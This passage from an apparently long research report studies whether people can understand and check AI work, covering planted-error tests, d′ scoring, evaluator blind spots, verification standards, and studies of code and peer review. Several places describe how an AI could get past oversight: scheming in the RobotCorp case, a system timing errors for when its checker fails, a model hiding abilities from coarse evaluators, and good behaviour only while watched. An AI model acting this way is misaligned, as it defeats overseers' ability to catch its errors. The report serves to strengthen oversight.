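- the choice of frame, meaning why this is the right decision to be making at all.

A manager could pass the first three tests and understand exactly why an AI coding agent is safe enough, but still be answering the wrong question if she has never asked whether training her programmers would work just as well.

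For each of the four, the decision-maker must show five abilities. She must reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the argument in her own words, and predict how it would hold up if something changed. She must also challenge the argument by finding its weaknesses, and revise it by working out what would have to change for it to support the decision.

She records the results in a Personal Understanding Statement, where she claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. For each part of the argument, she says whether she could defend it herself or is trusting someone else, and she justifies any such trust. She must also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap that doesn't affect the decision, but if a gap does affect it, she has to fill it, justify relying on somebody who understands it, or not decide. The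 final verdict can be that she doesn't understand enough, which makes the method close to a comprehension threshold for one person and one decision.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The main danger is scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it, though the team also considered ordinary mistakes. Four people played the experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks.

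Barrett and colleagues began with Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument was little use to RobotCorp because it relied on Google's internal oversight. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team could not justify deploying the agent, so it changed the question to whether RobotCorp should keep investing in controls and evidence. They consider their main finding to be that trying to justify their understanding improved the decision and the design of the system. That is a real benefit, but it does not show that the method measures how much people understand.

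The team devised tests that could measure a decision-maker's understanding. In one, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the situation, such as halving the number of human overseers, and the decision-maker predicts the effect of each. She passes if at least five predictions are correct or well reasoned. In another, she has to find every error planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. In a third, she explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes questions for 15 minutes. She passes only if the colleague can then restate the dangers correctly.

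Nobody took these tests, so it is unknown whether a typical executive could pass them, whether two examiners would give the same verdict, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Some of the tests would also share the weakness of self-report, because the decision-maker would mark her own answers.

The written records revealed more. One team member claimed to understand the safety justification well enough to continue the investment, but then listed three gaps, including how well the oversight controls performed and how quickly they would detect a problem. The decision depended on all three, so under the method's rule this person could not yet decide. The same team member was uneasy that the argument looked so complete, because a strong argument can make people feel they understand something before they do.

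Large companies would find it hard to avoid relying on trust. A chief executive may trust a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't say what would justify such a chain. Until someone does, a chief executive's statement could be honest and complete but still rely almost entirely on other people's understanding.

### Turning caught errors into a score

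Planting errors can give a numerical measure of an evaluator's understanding, but false alarms matter too, as they do for monitors. Two hypothetical reviewers each check 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones. The first catches 90 of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 30 sound ones, while the second catches 70 and wrongly rejects 10. Both are right 160 times out of 200, but the second lets through three times as many faulty programs.

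*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) studies this problem in people who make decisions with AI. It distinguishes between how well someone can tell good from bad and how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. The two reviewers are equally good at telling faulty programs from sound ones, but the first needs less evidence to call a program faulty. The study found that the design of an AI tool can change how much evidence people want, even if they are experts.

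Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, measures the ability to tell two things apart with a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a reviewer gives every program a suspicion rating. The ratings of the sound programs form a bell curve, and the ratings of the faulty ones form another, further up the scale. The index is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A tester can work it out from two percentages:

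d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who can't tell faulty work from sound work has a d′ of 0, no matter how much work they reject. Both imaginary reviewers have a d′ of about 1.81.

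Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use the sensitivity measure d′ to work out how much of an organisation's checking ability comes from its staff and how much from its software. If sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up. The values are squared because random mistakes partly cancel out, so four equally good, independent looks at a program double d′ rather than quadruple it.

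In the paper's example, evidence available without special training contributes 0.25 to the squared sensitivity, human skill contributes 2.46, and an automated checker contributes 6.25. With all three, the total is 8.96, and its square root, d′, is 2.993. Without the checker, the total is 2.71 and d′ is 1.645. The table assumes that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work. Its third row is not in the paper but follows from the same formula.

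| Who is checking | Squared sensitivity | d′ | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person, no checker | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 13% |
| Trained person, no checker | 2.71 | 1.645 | 50% |
| Untrained person with checker | 6.50 | 2.55 | about 82% |
| Trained person with checker | 8.96 | 2.993 | about 91% |

These figures are invented, but an organisation could measure its own by testing the same people with and without the checker, and by testing the checker alone. If the checker's own squared sensitivity is 6.25 but it adds only 3 to the staff's, the checker may be finding the same errors as the staff, or the staff may be using its evidence badly, for example by deferring to it. By the same formula, the staff would need a d′ of about 2.93 to catch 90% of errors without the checker, which is about 3.4 times their present skill on the squared scale. With the skill they already have, they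 could catch 79% of errors if they were willing to reject 20% of sound work.

Small tests give only rough estimates. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the trained staff without the checker could plausibly be catching anywhere from roughly 30% to 70% of errors. Such a test could show that they were well short of a 90% target, but it would miss a gradual decline.

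### Which evaluator should set the standard?

Suppose a rule required evaluators to catch 80% of errors. In Gan and Gan's example, an untrained person with the checker would pass and a trained person without it would fail. The developer could decide the result by choosing whom to test, so the rule has to specify the evaluators and their tools.

In practice, several people share the job of overseeing an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews each scan, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the tool's performance. The safety officer may be unable to read a scan, and the radiologist may not notice the tool getting slightly worse over six months, so each overseer needs a test for their own part of the work. Gaube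 and colleagues add that overseers also need the power to step in, so even a perfect test score is of little use if the overseer can't stop the system.

When deciding whether to deploy a system, it is sensible to test the people who will check it, under the conditions they will work in. A world expert's score would be little evidence of how well a company can check the system if the company doesn't employ her. But if the company's own staff fail, it may only need better staff. There is a much stronger case that people cannot understand the system at all if the best available experts fail even with good tools.

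The evaluators should also take the test with and without their AI checker. The aided score shows how well the present arrangement works. The unaided score shows how much understanding would remain if the checker broke down or shared the blind spots of the model it was checking. A rule based only on the unaided score would be too strict because it would ignore tools that catch errors, but using only the aided score could let human skill disappear unnoticed.

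Gan and Gan show why that might happen even in a well-run organisation. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from keeping its people in practice. In their example, training raises the share of errors caught from about 13% to 50% when the checker is down, but only from about 82% to 91% when it is working.

In a simulation, organisations weighed the cost of practice and training against the full harm from missed errors. With the weakest checker, staff and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and the staff still caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With the strongest checker, those figures were 99.3% and 21.5%, so the organisation with the best everyday results did worst when its checker failed. Its choice was reasonable if failures were rare and unrelated to errors, but an AI system trying to get something past its overseers would wait for the checker to fail.

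Retraining that starts after a failure takes time to help. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill in each period without practice, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have 1 unit of skill at the fourth decision, an organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. A threshold based on today's score would therefore need a margin for the skill people will lose before the training takes effect.

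Evidence from medicine suggests that people who rely on AI may lose skill. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. The nuclear industry tries to prevent skill loss by requiring regular practice and testing. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and takes an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with the amount of practice based on how many errors they need to catch.

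### Evaluators cannot see their own blind spots

Someone who plants errors has to know what a correct answer looks like, and as models improve, there may be no one who does. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what evaluators can still establish in that case.

The theory describes an observer by its partition, the way it divides things into groups whose members look the same to it. For example, suppose 20 worked solutions to maths problems have final answers from 0 to 9, and each answer has one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answers sorts the solutions into ten groups of two, and she can't tell which solution in each group has valid reasoning.

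Suppose the judge tests models by sending each one a solution and accepting any reply that looks the same to her. Mahran calls this the echo test, and proves that no test she can mark reveals more about which distinctions a model draws. A model that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and 8, so it must fail one of them. A model that can read the reasoning as well as the answer can ignore the reasoning and still pass, and the judge then can't tell it from a model that can't read reasoning.

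The test can therefore show that a model makes every distinction the judge makes, but it can't rule out that the model makes others. If the judge took failure as a sign that a model was hiding its abilities, she would accuse the honest model that misreads 8s and clear the one that was hiding something. Harder questions wouldn't help if she still read only the final answers.

The judge can't discover this problem by examining herself. A valid and a flawed solution with the same answer look identical to her, so she will give the same report on both, including how well she understood them. Mahran points out that a pass from an evaluator who is too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. This is a serious problem for a comprehension threshold, because evaluators who can no longer tell safe outputs from dangerous ones could sincerely report that nothing has changed.

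Someone who checks different things can reveal the blind spot. A second judge who read only the reasoning could tell the valid solutions from the flawed ones, and together the two judges could distinguish all 20. Another judge who read only the answers would add nothing. A company would therefore do better to combine people and tools that detect different things than to hire more reviewers of the same kind. For the same reason, someone outside the team being tested should write the planted-error test. But if no available person or tool can detect a distinction, no test will show that the evaluators are missing it.

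The theory treats perception as all or nothing, but real reviewers catch an error one day and miss it the next. It also covers only the ability to tell things apart, which takes less than understanding them, so a program that just copied its input would pass the echo test. And it proves that a model could hide an ability, but doesn't show how likely any model is to do so. A d′ score is still more useful for errors that testers know how to plant, but Mahran's result is a reason not to treat a good score as proof that evaluators would notice everything else.

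### Letting the weakest part decide

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding how a model works is the wrong condition for using it. They point out that nobody demands a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals rely on exams, monitoring, legal liability and the power to remove her licence. The paper calls for similar checks on each use of an AI system, and proposes a standard called Verification Coverage to report whether they exist.

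The standard has six components. The table gives their grades for how well existing rules in two fields provide each one:

| Component | What it asks | Medicine | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved purpose? | High | Medium |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | High | Low |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures after release? | Low | Low |
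| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | High | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Medium | Low |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set conditions for withdrawing the system? | Medium | Low |

For an individual system, each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall score, Verification Coverage, is the lowest of the six, so a developer can't make up for a missing safeguard with excellent results elsewhere. A hospital system with five components in place and no monitoring would average 0.83, but its Verification Coverage would be 0, and the hospital could not use it until someone added monitoring. The rule would immediately affect medicine, where a 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US regulator had a study planned to follow their performance after release.

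The minimum is useful for making decisions but poor for comparing systems. Konrad and colleagues graded five fields, and each had at least one low grade. If a low grade counted as 0, medicine would score the same as criminal justice, despite being much better overall. They therefore insist that anyone who reports the score also report all six components.

Deception is harder for Konrad and colleagues to address. They accept that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect hidden goals, but argue that it isn't enough. In one clinical study, researchers could find information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. The study shows that understanding a model's internals doesn't guarantee control over it, but not that the other safeguards would catch a model that behaved well whenever someone was checking.

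Verifier strength is the component closest to comprehension. It covers whether checks exist and whether evaluators stay accurate as models approach the evaluators' level of ability. But it is scored only 0 or 1, so a team that catches 50% of errors and one that catches 91% could both count as having a check. A regulator could fix this by setting a pass mark, such as a minimum d′ on planted errors, with and without AI help. Under the minimum rule, a developer whose evaluators fell below the mark could not then compensate with good record-keeping or a clear appeals process.

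## Do programmers understand the AI-written code they accept?

Programmers increasingly accept AI-written code that they have not read closely. If the code passes its tests, a task evaluation counts it as a success, whether or not anyone understands it. At least five recent experiments have tested the programmers' understanding as well as the code. AI help usually made people faster or their work more accurate. It did not clearly improve their understanding in any of the five experiments, and it made their understanding worse in three.

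Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who prompt an AI system and then use the code it writes. Researchers know much less about independent reviewers, who judge code that somebody else submits.

### Finding errors in familiar and unfamiliar code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted errors in programs that participants had just produced. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one small Java programming problem alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition. Everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), so differences in skill between people mostly cancel out.

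The problems were to remove the final line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different kinds of customer. Participants believed the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no reason to memorise their code. If a solution failed the researchers' tests, they revised it. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the two programs the participant had produced, and also showed them an unfamiliar program containing five errors. An error might turn a plus into a minus, reverse a condition or shift a number by one. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, with the problem description beside it.

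| | Self-written code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Marked places that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for each person's skill and the problem they were given. People took about 2.7 times as long to find an error in unseen code as in their own. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the tables clearly show that unseen code took longer.) They missed 20% of the errors in AI-assisted code and 11.5% of those in self-written code.

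People needed an estimated 22% less time per error in code they wrote themselves than in AI-assisted code, but the size of this difference is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%. The p-value is 0.043, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if AI help made no difference. The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code is much more certain.

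The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers typing a plus will notice a minus without thinking about what the program does. Memory helps people notice tampering, but not errors that were there from the start, because they remember the faulty version. The scores for code people had produced may therefore overstate how well they would catch an AI system's own mistakes.

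The programs were also tiny, and the chatbot was modest even for its time. It ran Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, with reasoning switched off. It failed the grading problem on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants often had to work out what had gone wrong. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model might widen the gap by leaving people less to do, or narrow it by writing code closer to what people expect.

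The unseen program comes closest to what a reviewer faces, which is a description of the task and code that someone else produced. People found 66.9% of the errors in it, knowing that it contained some. Real reviewers usually don't know whether the code contains errors, but they can run it, question its author and draw on years of work on the same project. The 66.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors reviewers catch at work, though it suggests that even prompting for code gives people an advantage that reviewers lack.

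Participants were slower to find errors afterwards if they had kept more of the chatbot's lines or copied more of the problem description into their prompts, especially if they had done both. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

### Better websites, less understanding

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

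The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The agent users did much worse, with an average score more than 0.80 standard deviations below that of the chatbot users. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user scored higher than about 79% of agent users.

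Balepur and colleagues then checked whether the quality of a student's website indicated how well the student understood it. In a regression, which predicts one quantity from others, a student's score on an earlier skills quiz and the kind of AI help they had together explained 40% of the variation in comprehension. Adding the website's accuracy raised this only to 42%. (These are adjusted R² values, which include a penalty for each extra predictor.) At equal accuracy, agent users still understood less.

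In this experiment, the task score added almost no information about comprehension beyond what the skills quiz and the type of AI already provided. Anyone who wants to know whether people understand an AI system's work therefore has to test their understanding directly. A separate comprehension threshold is useful for judging danger because developers can't reliably infer comprehension from task scores.

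The result has two limits. Nearly all the agent users built accurate websites, so their accuracy scores varied too little to explain much. Everyone also used the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, so the experiment compares people and tools but does not show how comprehension changes as models become more capable. Researchers would have to repeat it with weaker and stronger agents to find out.

The large overall gap in comprehension may exaggerate the loss that matters most to an evaluator. Half of the questions tested recall, for example by asking which of two equivalent pieces of code was in the student's program, but an evaluator normally has the code on the screen. Agent users also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for, but not clearly worse when asked how the website would behave if the code changed. Predicting the effect of a change is probably the most useful of these abilities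 for oversight.

In the final task, the students had to add features to their websites, such as a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better because they started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the former agent users did worse. Testers who ask evaluators to extend existing work therefore need to give them all the same starting point, or the scores will partly measure the quality of the code they started with.

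Differences in skill were also harder to see in the websites students built with the agent. Among chatbot users, students who did well on the skills quiz built more accurate websites. Novices and experts who used the agent did about equally well, but the novices still understood less. A manager who looked only at the agent users' websites could not have told which students were fit to check them.

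Reviewing the agent's edits helped a little, if at all. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and the six who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. But the students who reviewed changes had started with better skills, and they still scored lower on average than the chatbot users. One student rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

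### Why other experiments disagree

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied developers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell that code is wrong and why. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

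The quiz covered the library in general, not the code each person had written, so it measured learning more than the ability to check a particular program. But someone who doesn't know how a library works will struggle to judge code that uses it.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no significant loss of comprehension. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of nearly 4,000 lines, once without AI and once with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part of the task in about half the time. Their comprehension scores were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution Copilot offered, but got only 5 points on the comprehension test.

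Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students a realistic first assignment in a web application with more than 200 files. The students had to build a registration page, some with access to ChatGPT, and then a similar login page without AI or the web. They also sketched how the parts of the system fitted together. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, there was no major difference in comprehension between the students who had ChatGPT and those who didn't.

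| Study | Participants | What the test covered | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, mixed backgrounds | Errors in a short program they had produced | 80% found, against 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Their own website's code | Much lower scores |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | A library they had just used | 50%, against 67% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | An existing program they had changed | 48%, against 52%; not significant |
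| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 students | An existing program they had changed | No major difference |

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the two that found no clear loss are also the smallest. With about ten people in each group, a standard significance test has a less than even chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Balepur and colleagues found. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the students always worked without Copilot first, so they already had practice with the application when they started using Copilot. That practice should have raised their scores with Copilot and may have hidden a loss. The students also had only half an hour per feature in a large, unfamiliar program, so even without AI they answered only about half of the questions correctly and had less understanding to lose.

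Averages can also hide large differences between people. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and carried out their changes themselves. Understanding-gated developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. AI-steered developers finished quickly with AI but struggled without it and understood little of what they had built. The researchers derived these types partly from the same performance and questionnaire data, so the types would be expected to differ in comprehension. A new study would need to sort new participants by how they use AI before testing what they understand.

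Shen and Tamkin saw a similar spread among people with the AI assistant. Four who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the average without AI, and were nearly as fast as those who handed over everything. Two who generated code and then asked about it until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more curious. In Qiao and colleagues' study, students with higher comprehension went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code they had just written, but they too may simply have been more curious.

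The code in all five experiments was simple enough for people to understand, and the programmers who lost understanding did so because they were less involved in the work. If an AI developer's staff failed a comprehension test, the developer would therefore need to retest them with enough time, and a good reason, to study the code. If they then passed, they would need to change their working habits, but the developer would have no reason to pause the model on the grounds that people couldn't understand its code. Until those habits changed, however, an error in code that nobody had read would be just as likely to get through as one in code that nobody could understand.

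Better models may make the habits harder to keep. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided developers learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study also thought their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. If so, people have fewer chances to learn how a model's code works when the model makes fewer mistakes. Their understanding could then fall as the model's task scores rise, even if the code became no more complicated.

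### Comprehension debt

Programmers have talked about "technical debt" since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money, because the team saves time now but has extra work later. Comprehension debt applies the same idea to understanding. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, use the term for code that developers accept before they can explain, change and maintain it safely. Other researchers call something similar cognitive debt, which Tavantzis and colleagues define, in effect, as a comprehension gap that builds up over time.

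In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants took about 14 and a half minutes to solve a problem with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes without it. Searching the AI-assisted program for errors then took them only half a minute longer, so the chatbot still saved them around 10 minutes overall. But they also missed more errors, and nobody can tell how much that matters without knowing what the program is for.

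Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. One interviewee, who used to see a few hundred lines of changes a week and now sees 10,000 or 20,000, said "there is really no way to read it". Another described a backlog of changes waiting for review, because colleagues produced code quickly but didn't review all of it. At one organisation, AI-written code was projected to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate.

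The code could also be hard to read for reasons other than its length. Interviewees complained that agents added new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and left old versions in place, so readers had to understand both the old code and the new. An agent could also turn a vague request into a large, plausible program before the developer had decided what they wanted.

These developers knew the risk they were taking. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt he had no choice but to continue. Such admissions are more credible because people who build coding agents have reason to be optimistic about them. The interviews show that the problem exists at some leading companies, but not how common it is or how many failures it has caused.

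When a bug appeared in code that nobody understood, some teams asked an AI agent to find and fix it, then ran the old tests to check that nothing else had broken. Only 54% of survey respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. It keeps the software running, but the company comes to depend on AI to explain and repair the work that its own people are supposed to oversee.

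Another idea is to stop trying to understand the code and keep only its specification and tests, so that an agent can rewrite the program whenever necessary. People would then have to understand what the program should do and whether the tests cover it, which is usually less work than reading the program. Since nobody would need to understand the code itself, this approach is only as reliable as the tests, unless the team also proves mathematically that the code meets its specification. Two-thirds of respondents thought regenerating software in this way would be effective.

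Debt can also lead to more debt. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long team project. Some let AI make design decisions they couldn't yet evaluate. When something later went wrong, they didn't understand the program they had created, so they relied on AI even more. Unfamiliar technology, deadlines and an expectation that they would use AI all pushed them to rely on it, and many junior developers face the same pressures at work.

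Other students recovered. They learned more about the technology, worked in small steps that they could test, edited the AI's plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the result. Looser deadlines and a class on working with AI seemed to help. Cassee and colleagues note that their multiple-choice survey questions did not detect the students who had given up their judgement. They found the problem only when students described it in their own words.

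### When somebody else reviews the code

Code review normally gives two people a chance to understand a program, the person who writes it and a colleague who reads it. AI help can weaken the author's check even if the reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose that authors and reviewers miss errors independently, at the rates Oertel and colleagues found. An author who wrote the code unaided misses 11.5% of errors, an author who used AI misses 20%, and a reviewer who has never seen the code misses 33.1%. Then 0.115 × 0.331, or about 3.8%, of errors get past both people when the author worked unaided, and 0.20 × 0.331, or about 6.6%, when the author used AI. Without an independent reviewer, 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code get through.

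Real figures would probably be worse than these, because a subtle error is likely to fool both people. Planted errors are also fairly crude, whereas training can teach a model to write wrong code that looks right. But the calculation shows why it matters whether anyone besides the author reviews the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied code review on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer there proposes a change in a pull request, and others can comment before someone merges it into the program. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Projects also merged agent-written changes several times faster and with less discussion.

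However, a reviewer may approve a change quickly and without comment either because it is simple and clear or because they have stopped reading. More encouragingly, the share of merged agent-written changes that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes.

Yu and colleagues, whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes over time and commented on fewer. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a review but each review is less thorough. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, agent-written changes look more independently reviewed than human-written ones if the developer who prompted the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less so otherwise. Counting that developer seems generous, because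 they may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

To explain these patterns, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. They theorised that AI can make software better or worse, depending on how expert a team's reviewers are and how the team organises their work. The theory is plausible, but it is based on what programmers argue online and still needs testing.

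Many projects now also use AI to review code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers on GitHub responded to more than 50,000 review comments by AI agents. Developers acted on about 71% of them. When they explained why they had not acted on a comment, they most often said that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was intentional. This shows that at least some developers check what the AI reviewer tells them. But the best predictor of whether they acted on a comment was whether it included replacement code, which takes little understanding to use.

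None of this field data measures how many errors reviewers missed. The experiments also included few expert reviewers. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and within that group, those who used AI still scored lower than those who didn't. However, they were learning a new library, not reviewing code. In Oertel and colleagues' sample, people who rated themselves as better programmers found errors faster, while those with more years in the profession were slightly slower after controlling for skill. Years of experience may therefore be a poor substitute for testing reviewers directly.

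A better experiment would give experienced reviewers AI-written changes to software they already work on, with errors planted in some of the changes. Reviewers would have their usual tools and as much time as they usually take. The researchers would also have to check that people told to review without AI didn't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

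## Can scientific peer review tell whether AI-assisted work is right?

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks a few experts to read it and recommend whether to accept it. This is peer review, the main check on most new scientific work. Researchers have a better idea of how many errors it misses than of how many code review misses, because medical journals began testing their reviewers in the 1990s by planting errors in papers. On average, the reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious ones. If reviewers now missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-assisted papers, they would be doing no worse than before.

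### How well reviewers did before AI

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues made up a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the write-up and sent it to every reviewer for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who replied, 68% did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The same year, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two.

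Schroter and colleagues ran a larger study in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal recruited 607 reviewers and gave them three published trials with nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

| Study | Reviews | Serious errors planted | Average share found |
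|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 29% to 33% |

Reviewers can reach a sensible verdict without finding every error. In Baxt and colleagues' study, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper, although they had found only 39% of its major errors on average. The 15 who wanted to accept it had found 17%. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of finding a given error, and their misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one of them would find it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

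Much of the trouble seems to have been reviewers' lack of attention rather than a failure to understand the papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback for 616 reviewers and found no improvement in their reports, although results varied a lot between trials. In the one trial that recorded time, a review took just under two hours, with or without training.

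In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers using an online checklist of what a trial report should contain spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. The usual process is a weak comparison, since *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of such deficiencies. But if a beginner can notice that a paper never explains how patients were assigned to treatment groups, an experienced reviewer who misses the omission could almost certainly have understood it. A checklist is less help with errors that nobody thought to include.

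Computer scientists have tested peer review for consistency rather than error detection. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, split its reviewers at random into two committees and put about 170 of its 1,678 submissions through the whole review process twice, once with each committee. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees again disagreed on about a quarter. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) calculates that the figure falls to 16.0% if near-misses, such as a weak acceptance and a strong rejection, count as agreement.

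Disagreeing on a quarter of all papers can mean that each committee rejects half of what the other accepts. Suppose two committees each accept 100 of the same 400 papers and disagree on 100. Then 50 papers got in only with the first committee and 50 only with the second. Committees that chose at random would have disagreed on 150 on average. The committees agreed no more easily on the best papers. At the 2021 conference, one committee picked 29 papers for talks and special mention and the other picked 25, with three in common.

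These experiments do not measure how often reviewers accept wrong results, because two committees can agree that a paper is correct and still disagree about whether it is interesting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

Ordinary peer review is therefore a poor model for a comprehension threshold with a fixed pass mark. If the threshold required reviewers to find 80% of planted errors, the reviewers in all three medical studies would have failed on papers written entirely by people. To find out what AI has changed, researchers would have to give reviewers comparable human-written and AI-assisted papers and measure the difference in how many errors they find.

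### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

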